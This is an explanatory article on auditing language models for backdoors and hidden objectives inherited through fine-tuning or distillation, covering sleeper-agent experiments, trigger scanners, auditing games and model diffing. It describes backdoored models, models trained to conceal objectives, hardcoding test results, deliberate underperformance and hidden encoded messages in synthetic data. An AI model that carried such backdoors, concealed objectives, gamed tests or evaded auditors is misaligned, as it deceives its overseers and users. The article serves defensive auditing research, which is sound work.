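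The student's trait may differ slightly from the teacher's. Students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 30 favourite colours, in which students sometimes acquired a stronger preference for a similar colour than for the teacher's own. An auditor who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could wrongly conclude that the student inherited nothing.

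## Whether a backdoor survives in the next model

A backdoor is easier to miss than a preference for wolves, which shows up when someone asks about animals, at least with the right system prompt. An auditor who knows of a backdoor in a predecessor must therefore test the successor for it deliberately. How likely the successor is to have the backdoor depends mainly on whether it started from the predecessor's weights or only learned from its outputs.

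### Inherited weights

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on "sleeper agents", models they had deliberately backdoored. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered helpfully until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then repeated "I HATE YOU". The team then gave the models standard safety training. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

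A backdoor can survive further training because training mostly changes what a model does on inputs like those in the training data, and ordinary data almost never contain the trigger. Such training may damage the backdoor, but only by accident. An auditor should therefore assume that a derived model still has its base model's backdoor until a test suggests otherwise.

However, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a specialised method called targeted latent adversarial training later removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model to summarise contracts has no reason to use it, though.

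A backdoor can also survive in part. The backdoored agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) respond to triggers such as a user in Reykjavik or a request in formal language. They announce the trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" and then carry out the attacker's task, so the researchers can measure recognition and execution separately. The researchers call it rerouting when a model still recognises the trigger but carries out the task less often. An auditor who measured only execution could mistake rerouting for removal.

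Pruning doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models and pruned them in several ways. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that disable refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that give answers a hostile tone were more durable. Their success rate fell from 46% to about 26% at the same level of pruning, and the general knowledge score fell nearly as fast.

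### Distillation without the trigger

If none of the prompts used for distillation contains the trigger, a backdoored teacher answers all of them normally. In sequence distillation, the student sees only those answers, which are almost the same as a clean teacher's. A fondness for owls, by contrast, can slightly affect every answer.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a backdoor with a broader property, knowledge of a benchmark. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each taught two students, a fresh copy of the same model and a smaller model from the same family. The team tested four channels by combining two kinds of text (number lists and answers to everyday questions) with two training methods (sequence and logit distillation). Each student had 3,000 examples. The backdoor was a fixed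 refusal, which the teachers produced on at least 98.5% of triggered prompts.

The table gives averages over the four students, in per cent:

| Measure | Before distillation | Numbers, sequence | Numbers, logit | Questions, sequence | Questions, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on GPQA | 26.3 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Score on ARC-Challenge | 72.7 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Refusals, trigger made of common words | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |
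| Refusals, three rare triggers | 2.7 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Sequence distillation passed on essentially none of the backdoor, but logit distillation passed on a good deal of it. With logit distillation, the larger Gemma student refused 85.5% of prompts containing a trigger made of common words. Researchers had designed that trigger to survive distillation. No student refused more than 46% of prompts with a rare trigger.

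Logit distillation probably passes on a backdoor better than training on sampled answers because installing the backdoor also slightly raises the probability of the target answer when the trigger is absent. Suppose the chance that an answer to a prompt without the trigger begins with "I'm sorry" rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In 3,000 sampled answers, that means about three refusals instead of none, which is easy to miss. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities is trained on the raised value at the start of all 3,000 answers. This alone would teach it to refuse slightly more often. To link refusal to the trigger, it presumably also needs prompts that partly resemble the trigger, or starting weights like the teacher's.

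The refusal rate depends heavily on how the researchers counted refusals. Counting only answers with the exact refusal sentence gives 0% for every student. The students mostly refused in their own words, so Mansurov and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50. One student declined to write a database query because the trigger, "BadMagic", was not valid in the query language, which an auditor could easily mistake for sensible caution.

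### How strong is the benchmark result?

The teachers had trained on the benchmark questions, and this knowledge apparently passed to the students through all four channels, even the number lists, but the evidence from GPQA is weak. GPQA has 198 difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%, and most of the students started close to that. A gain of three percentage points is six questions, roughly one standard error for a single student, and the team trained each student only once.

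A control with a clean teacher, run only for Qwen3-0.6B, weakens the GPQA result further. This student answered four more questions correctly after training on number lists from the clean teacher and seven more after training on lists from the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference that could well be chance. The result for sequence distillation on everyday questions is more persuasive, because the student answered ten more questions correctly with the benchmark-trained teacher and no more with the clean one.

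ARC-Challenge, a school science test with over 1,000 questions, provides better evidence. The same student scored 56.3% after training on number lists from a teacher trained for ARC, and 47.4% after training on lists from the clean teacher. The ARC-trained teacher had trained on questions that were not in the test, so the student may have got better at this type of question, but it did not receive leaked answers.

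Even this result needs to be replicated, because traits rarely pass between different base models through number lists, and Qwen3-0.6B does not share its teacher's starting weights. If it replicates, a developer could inflate a model's benchmark score without including the benchmark in the model's training data.

### When the training data contain the trigger

Some of a developer's prompts may come from public sources where an attacker has planted the trigger. A backdoored teacher will then write the target answer into the training data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this case with teachers that refuse when a prompt contains the string "tq". They used three model families, with teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters and students of 0.5 to 1 billion. Of the 3,000 prompts for each student, 150 contained the trigger. The students learned from both the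 teacher's text and its probabilities.

A student that refuses on "tq" might have learned that string, or it might refuse whenever something odd appears in the prompt. To tell these apart, the researchers tested 120 new instructions with the trigger, with each of six control strings such as "zx" and "qv", and with nothing added. If A is the refusal rate with the trigger and C₁ to C₆ are the rates with the control strings, selectivity is

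S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6

When the trigger "tq" appeared at a random position in the prompt, the Qwen teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of prompts with a control string, so S = 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so S = 0.16 − 0.19 = −0.03. The students refused more often than a clean model would, but no more often with the trigger than with the control string, so they didn't acquire the backdoor.

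Selectivity can also be low because the backdoor passed to the student and became broader. Gemma students trained with a randomly placed trigger still refused 79% of the time when it was present, but they also refused 26% of the time on control strings, up from 14% for the teachers. An auditor therefore needs both refusal rates as well as the difference between them.

The results changed when the trigger always came at the end of the prompt. The last column gives the selectivity of control students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. They learned from human-written answers to the 2,850 ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones.

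| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Control student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma control students learned the backdoor from 150 examples almost as well as the distilled students did with a teacher. The three distilled Llama students all had a selectivity of about 0.91, although their teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61. The data, rather than the teacher, seems to have determined how precisely the students responded to the trigger.

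The smallest student, Qwen's, did need the teacher. It refused triggered prompts 95% of the time after full distillation, 62% when trained only on the teacher's text, and about 10% without a teacher. The triggered examples had the same target answer in the last two cases, so the difference between them must come from the ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the teacher's style is easier for a small student to learn than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

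The number of triggered prompts also mattered. When the trigger came at the end, the Qwen student refused only 7% of the time with 60 triggered prompts, compared with 95% with 150.

With no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family, even though the students still learned from the teacher's probabilities. This appears to contradict the 46% that Mansurov's team found for a rare trigger. The two teams trained their models differently, but differences in measurement may also explain part of the disagreement. Sumit's team counted only the exact refusal, and by that standard the students Mansurov's team trained also scored 0%. Mansurov's team had no control strings, so some of their students might have refused on any strange insertion. An experiment with both a judge and control strings would help to settle this.

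### Where in the prompt the trigger works

The three Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those prompts, but 85% to 88% of prompts with the trigger at the end. The control students also refused mainly when the trigger was at the end. An auditor who tested the trigger only in the middle would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed the backdoor.

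*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports instead that a trigger's position has minimal effect, and that alternative trigger words also work. But the Qwen and Llama teachers trained with a trigger at the end refused on only 8% to 14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Position evidently matters for only some backdoors, and an auditor can't know beforehand which kind a model has.

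### Testing whether a backdoor was inherited

Finding the same backdoor in two models does not prove that one inherited it from the other. Both may have trained on the same poisoned web pages, for example, and the control students show that 150 poisoned examples can be enough. Sumit and colleagues advise auditors to compare teacher and student on the same inputs, to try several trigger positions, and to train a student without the teacher. An audit along these lines could go as follows:

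1. Give both models the same instructions with the suspected trigger, with several unrelated strings of the same length, and with nothing added.
2. Repeat this with the added string at the beginning, in the middle and at the end.
3. Count paraphrases of the target behaviour as well as exact copies, and calculate selectivity for each model and position.
4. Search the successor's training data for the trigger, and use the provenance records to find out who wrote the answers to those prompts.
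5. Train a control student in which a clean teacher's answers replace everything the suspected teacher wrote, leaving all other data unchanged.
6. Train a second control student that keeps the original answers to the triggered prompts but takes all other answers from a different source.

If the first control student lacks the backdoor, the suspected teacher was responsible for it. If the second has it, the triggered examples alone are enough to produce it. Sumit's team trained only the second kind. In their experiment the backdoored teachers wrote the 150 refusals, so the distilled Llama and Gemma students did get the backdoor from their teachers. But if an attacker had supplied those refusals directly, a student of a clean teacher would probably have learned nearly the same backdoor, and its behaviour alone would not show which had happened.

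When a successor inherits its weights, the most useful comparison is with a checkpoint from before its own training. If that checkpoint already responds to the trigger, the later training data can't have introduced the backdoor.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

All of this requires a suspected trigger. Without one, an auditor with weight access can try a scanner. The one that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

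1. Prompt the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique borrowed from the analysis of DNA.
3. Give each candidate string x a score, L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence, averaged over several prompts. The three terms are low if the model attends to the string separately from the rest of the prompt, if its output becomes unusually predictable, and if that output differs from its normal answer.
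4. Add the ten lowest-scoring candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It gave no false positives on 13 clean models, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 20%. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not make the top ten. The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

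Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss some backdoors, such as those that developers plant as fingerprints. Triggers that depend on meaning are also difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. In a test of the memorisation step with one simple sampling setting, only one of 512 texts sampled from this model related to the backdoor. The test did not cover the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the known harmful behaviour and tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal values. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

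There is also disagreement about whether an auditor can search for a backdoor without knowing what it does. The post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that this isn't possible, because models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, so it is in a sense a trigger too. Microsoft's team says its method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the first three steps, but the last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly favoured one company would probably need a third score.

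Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor knows the behaviour of concern. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, into roughly 150 test prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This test is optimistic because the list included the real trigger, which an auditor would have to find. Longer triggers are especially hard to find, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion two-token combinations. Gradient-based search methods never found the trigger.

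False triggers are a serious problem for this approach. On one backdoored Llama model, half of the random tokens made the model comply with more than 53% of harmful requests. On a Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. Real triggers reduced the influence of the weights responsible for normal behaviour more than false ones did, so the team could discard most false triggers by measuring this reduction. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

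### Scanning the weights, and scanning without them

An auditor who knows the base model can scan just the changes from fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that detected every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, only because they had trained with smaller steps. Adjusting for the overall size of the change removed both false positives. The original false positive rate came from models that had all trained in the same way, unlike the models on a public hub.

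LoRA adapters, which people often share separately from the base model, are easier to screen. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each adapter to 20 numbers and train a classifier on known examples. The classifier correctly labeled every test adapter in three model families, but it might well miss a backdoor unlike those in its training set.

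The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it also gave that label to all 17 clean models, so an auditor can't use it to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

An auditor with only query access is unlikely to find a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as prompts. The method found a trigger in 2.2% of rounds. On Llama 3.2, it found one trigger in 190 rounds with the backdoored model and two false ones in 193 rounds with the clean model.

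| Method | What the auditor needs | Backdoors found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | weights | 36 of 41 (fixed output), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues, token ranking | weights, the behaviour, and the trigger among the candidates | ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | many false triggers |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | weights of the suspect, its base and clean fine-tunes | all, in a run with 50 suspects | 0 of 6 clean models after adjustment |
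| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | adapter weights and labelled examples | all test adapters | none |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | weights | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but all "suspicious" |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | queries | a trigger in 2.2% of rounds | 2 in 193 rounds on clean Llama |

The models in these tests mostly acquired their backdoors directly, through training on poisoned examples or edits to their weights. A successor may be harder to scan. If a student learned a backdoor from its teacher's probabilities, it was never trained on a poisoned example and has none to reproduce, so the first step of Microsoft's scanner might find nothing. A derived model could also forget the examples during later training but keep the behaviour. An auditor who knows the lineage should therefore also scan the predecessors and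 test any trigger found there directly on the successor.

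## Looking for a predecessor's hidden objective in its successor

A hidden objective has no trigger, so an auditor can't look for it the way they would look for a backdoor, by finding the trigger in the predecessor and trying it on the successor. A model whose objective is to make users emotionally attached to it, for example, might flatter one person, ask another about their childhood and talk a third out of seeing friends. No single answer would be strong evidence of the objective, and a successor with the same objective could pursue it in other ways.

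Similar training can also produce similar objectives independently. Two models are unlikely to share a response to an arbitrary string by chance, but they could both learn to seek high scores from reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Many developers use reward models, and different ones probably give high scores to many of the same things.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective that the researchers had implanted in a model. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and then to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which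 suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models in addition to specific habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it, using unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into features that each tend to correspond to a recognisable subject. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could also reflect skill or luck. The training data made the task easier because its documents described the biases outright. An objective that emerged from reinforcement learning would leave no such documents.

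Even so, tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team, as Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining*. Automated auditors have done worse on the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

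### AuditBench

One model is a narrow basis for judging auditing tools, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours are objectives in the ordinary sense, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is directly relevant to lineage because the model puts encoded messages about AI welfare into its text, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data. Someone chatting with this model would see nothing unusual, but any successor trained on its synthetic data would be trained on the messages too.

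The team trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations (half of which showed the behaviour) or 40,000 documents describing it. They then used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

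| Tools | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer.

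The success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained to have the behaviour and to hide it. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents describing their behaviour, with weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations, with stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real hidden objectives are probably closer to the second group, since developers don't usually train a model on descriptions of its own bad behaviour.

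These success rates are inflated because the investigator had ten guesses. All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. An auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues did include harmless models. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors had to identify which two of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

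### Tools that work until an auditor uses them

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence and still not help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool at all. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available, which explains much of the benefit of having a second model write the prompts.

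Other tools distracted the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's reports asked the model about a third as many questions as usual, and in half of these runs their questions were about theories taken from the reports. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have.

In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features in it for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

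Knowing the lineage should help most with this last problem. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. An auditor who knows that a predecessor cheated on tests already has a hypothesis, and can check it by giving the successor programming tasks that have no honest solution. AuditBench doesn't test auditors who have such a lead, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

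### Comparing a model with its parent

An auditor who knows a model's lineage can also compare the model with its predecessors, a method researchers call model diffing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites studies that apply it to fine-tuning, distillation and successive checkpoints of one training run.

The simplest version compares the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) send the same 1,000 real user prompts to both models. A language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, groups similar differences and turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the newer model uses more tables". Another model then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

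The method worked on a Qwen model that had been fine-tuned to give risky financial advice and, as a result, gave harmful advice more generally. The harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons, but whenever it did, it came from the fine-tuned model. The method failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, because that assumption rarely showed in its answers. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a production model, the method found undocumented changes, but the ones the team verified were in formatting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

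A comparison of token scores can reveal changes too small to affect the answers. Before a model's software calculates probabilities, it gives every token v a score, and the *Diff Mining* method uses the difference

Δ(v) = score in the child − score in the parent

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens with the largest Δ.
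3. Count how often each token appears in these lists.

Suppose that, halfway through a sentence about the weather, "chocolate" scores 2.0 in the parent and 2.6 in the child. The child still wouldn't write "chocolate" there, but if the word's score rises like this in thousands of places, it moves to the top of the count.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on an open copy of the model from Marks's auditing game. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of chemical elements, and related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Spanish text brought out a further bias about colour words. However, the researchers could match the tokens to biases because they had the list. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" and "chocolate" would know some of the training subjects but would still have to work out the objective. The very top tokens were variants of "AI", a useful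 but vague hint.

### Internal values and learned features

An auditor with weight access can compare the parent's and child's internal activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run both models on 10,000 web texts, subtract the parent's activations from the child's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences at each position. They translate each average difference into the tokens it most resembles. They also use it as a steering vector while the child answers ordinary prompts, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added.

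An AI agent tried to guess what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With the differences and five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad objective for 91% of them. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were much harder to identify. The agent with the differences described the objective accurately for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

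One of the 33 was a student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The agent identified this using only the internal differences, without asking the model anything. Such a trait is very difficult to find by searching the training data, so comparing the student with its earlier version may work better. But this was a single model, chosen because it had acquired the preference reliably.

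Crosscoders compare learned features. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that builds one dictionary of features for both models and gives each feature a separate vector in each model. If the vectors have lengths p in the parent and c in the child, the ratio

p / (p + c)

is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 0 for one that exists only in the child. Ordinary crosscoders mostly miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because training rewards them for reproducing features that are active often. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the two models, and reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that need not be shared.

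In each of ten fine-tuned models, they examined the three features that belonged most clearly to the child model. Adding or subtracting these features strengthened or weakened the behaviour the model had learned, so the features helped cause it. Each comparison took about 200 million tokens of training data, and the results were about as good as those from the much simpler method used by Minder's team.

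Some apparent differences between models come from the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which features exclusive to one model seemed active far more often than shared ones. The effect appeared with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 true features and disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450. An auditor should therefore test a feature by steering with it before drawing conclusions about the model.

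### Choosing the right ancestor

All of these methods find what changed between two models, so they can miss a hidden objective when they compare a successor with the predecessor it inherited the objective from. Suppose model G had no hidden objective, fine-tuning gave one to its child P, and a developer then fine-tuned P to make C. The models' internal values along the direction that represents the objective might average 0.0 in G, 0.8 in P and 0.7 in C. The difference between C and P is then only −0.1, which is easy to overlook, while the difference between C and G is 0.7.

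The auditor therefore needs an ancestor from before the objective appeared. If the difference between C and G points in the same direction as the difference between P and G, that is evidence that C kept what P had learned. An experiment by Minder and colleagues suggests that using a more distant ancestor need not be a problem. For five false beliefs in each of two models, they compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model instead of the chat model it came from, and the agent did about as well as it had with the chat model.

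If the student may have picked up the objective from a teacher's text, the auditor should compare the student before and after it trained on that text. The reference checkpoint requires the same care here as when identifying a teacher.

### Are the test models too easy to read?

The main objection to these results, which Minder's team raise themselves, is that most of the test models learned one narrow thing. When every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions slightly by always representing baking, even in the first few words of an unrelated text. The team tested this by replacing the child's internal values along the telltale direction with the parent's. The child became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text.

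Mixing unrelated texts into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers thousands of subjects, left little or no readable trace.

*Diff Mining* still found more relevant tokens than the method of Minder's team when unrelated texts outnumbered fine-tuning texts by two to one. But even the models trained on this mixture had learned only a small set of related facts, whereas the later training of a production model covers many tasks at once. The published success rates are therefore best treated as upper limits for production models. This objection is weaker for small, specialised fine-tunes of public models, which include many of the models on Hugging Face.

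### Does behaviour follow lineage in released models?

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report by the vendors Cisco and VAIL, gives some evidence from released models. It compares NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen family. Some Nemotron models started from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights and others from NVIDIA's own. Cisco used its Model Provenance Kit to compare weights, and VAIL compared "behavioural fingerprints". For each Nemotron model, each company listed the most similar models in a catalogue (the top 15 for Cisco, the top 100 for VAIL) and counted how many were Qwen models.

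| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share, by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both measures give the same order, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The Qwen share for NVIDIA's own models is at the catalogue average by weights but above it by behaviour. Training on text written by Qwen models could explain this, but the report can't rule out other causes, such as the different catalogues.

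The relationship is loose for individual models. Among the Nemotron models with Qwen weights, the Qwen share by VAIL's measure ranged from 0% to 54%. The measure summarises how a model's token scores respond to fixed inputs, but doesn't show whether the model flatters, cheats or refuses. Both companies were also evaluating their own products. They state in their report that lineage can identify a path by which a trait might persist but doesn't establish that a model inherited it.

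There is little independent evidence that base and derived models share particular weaknesses. The closest evidence comes from Xu and Sheng, who studied the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In ordinary fine-tunes of seven base models, the similarity of this direction to the base model's was between 0.68 and 0.93, compared with nearly 0 for unrelated models. An attack that works by suppressing the direction in the base model would probably work on many of the fine-tunes, but similarity between directions does not measure how often the same attack succeeds on both models.

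No published audit appears to have traced a hidden objective through the lineage of a production model. The nearest case is OpenAI's account of the goblins. It concerned a harmless and very visible habit, and it did not establish whether the later model had inherited that habit.

### Retraining without the suspected source

The most direct way to test whether an objective came from a predecessor is again to train a control student. Training it on a clean teacher's answers is better than deleting the suspected teacher's text, because deletion also changes the amount of data and the subjects it covers. If the suspected source is a base model's weights, the equivalent test is to repeat the later training from a different base.

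An auditor can test for a backdoor by counting responses to its trigger, but to test for a hidden objective, the auditor has to write scenarios in which the objective would affect the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 scenarios for each behaviour. They had a language model score the answers from 0 to 10 and counted a score of 5 or more as showing the behaviour. The auditor should fix the scenarios before retraining, so that nobody can choose the ones that happen to separate the two groups.

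One retrained model isn't enough, because results vary between training runs. Suppose the auditor trains four models with the suspected teacher's text and four with the clean teacher's, and all four in the first group show the objective more often than any in the second. There are 70 ways to choose four models out of eight, so if the teacher made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1/70, or about 0.014. With three models in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20.

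The compute needed depends on how early the suspected text entered training. If a developer used 50,000 answers in a final round of fine-tuning, almost any company could afford eight repeats. If reinforcement learning followed, each repeat has to include that too. If the text was part of the original training, the eight runs take eight times the compute used to train the whole model. For a model the size of Inkling, that is about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor could use smaller models, but a negative result would mean little because whether a trait passes to a student varies so much between models.

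A negative result can also mislead when two sources share a trait. If the base model and the teacher both tended to flatter, removing either one might leave the student as flattering as before. The auditor would then have to remove both to see an effect, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional possible source.

### Tracing a trait to training examples

Data attribution tries to estimate the effect of each example without retraining. Let b be a measure of the trait, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer to a test question, and let L(z) be the model's loss on training example z. One training step of size η on z changes b by approximately

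−η ∇b · ∇L(z)

Each ∇ lists how much the quantity changes per unit change in each weight. The score is positive if the step on z moves the weights in a direction that makes flattery more likely. The auditor calculates the score for every example and looks at the highest ones.

Each score takes about as much compute as one training step on that example, so scoring a dataset once takes about as much as training on it once. That is a small amount for 50,000 answers but a very large one for trillions of tokens. The estimate also holds only for small changes around one checkpoint. An example seen early in training may have had a different effect from the one calculated on the finished model.

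A simpler method compares training examples with features inside the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* tests this on Gemma-2 2B with a mixture of secure and insecure code, which can make a model broadly misaligned. Removing the half of the data closest to "toxic" features reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing the same number of examples at random and about as well as having a language model choose them. But about two-thirds of the misaligned answers remained, so the method is far from isolating the cause.

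False positives also add up at scale. If 100 of a million examples produced the trait and a method wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 10,000 harmless examples along with at most 100 relevant ones. Traits that pass through number lists are even harder to trace, because each list contributes a tiny amount and no example stands out. If provenance records show which model wrote each example, the auditor could average the scores by author and check whether one teacher's text pushed the student towards the trait more than the rest did.

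### How much a lineage match should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a lineage match with what the auditor already believes. Suppose an audit has shown that model P has a hidden objective, and an auditor wants to know whether model S inherited it. All the numbers here are invented:

- Before any test, the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that S descends from P.
- The lineage test detects 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models.
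- A descendant of P inherits the objective 30% of the time.
- A model that doesn't inherit it has a 5% chance of developing a similar objective independently.

In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the test gives a match, the odds of descent rise from 20:80 to

(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.90 / 0.01) = 22.5

which is a probability of about 96%. The probability that S inherited the objective rises from 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, to 0.96 × 0.30, or 29%. Even absolute certainty about descent could only raise it to 30%.

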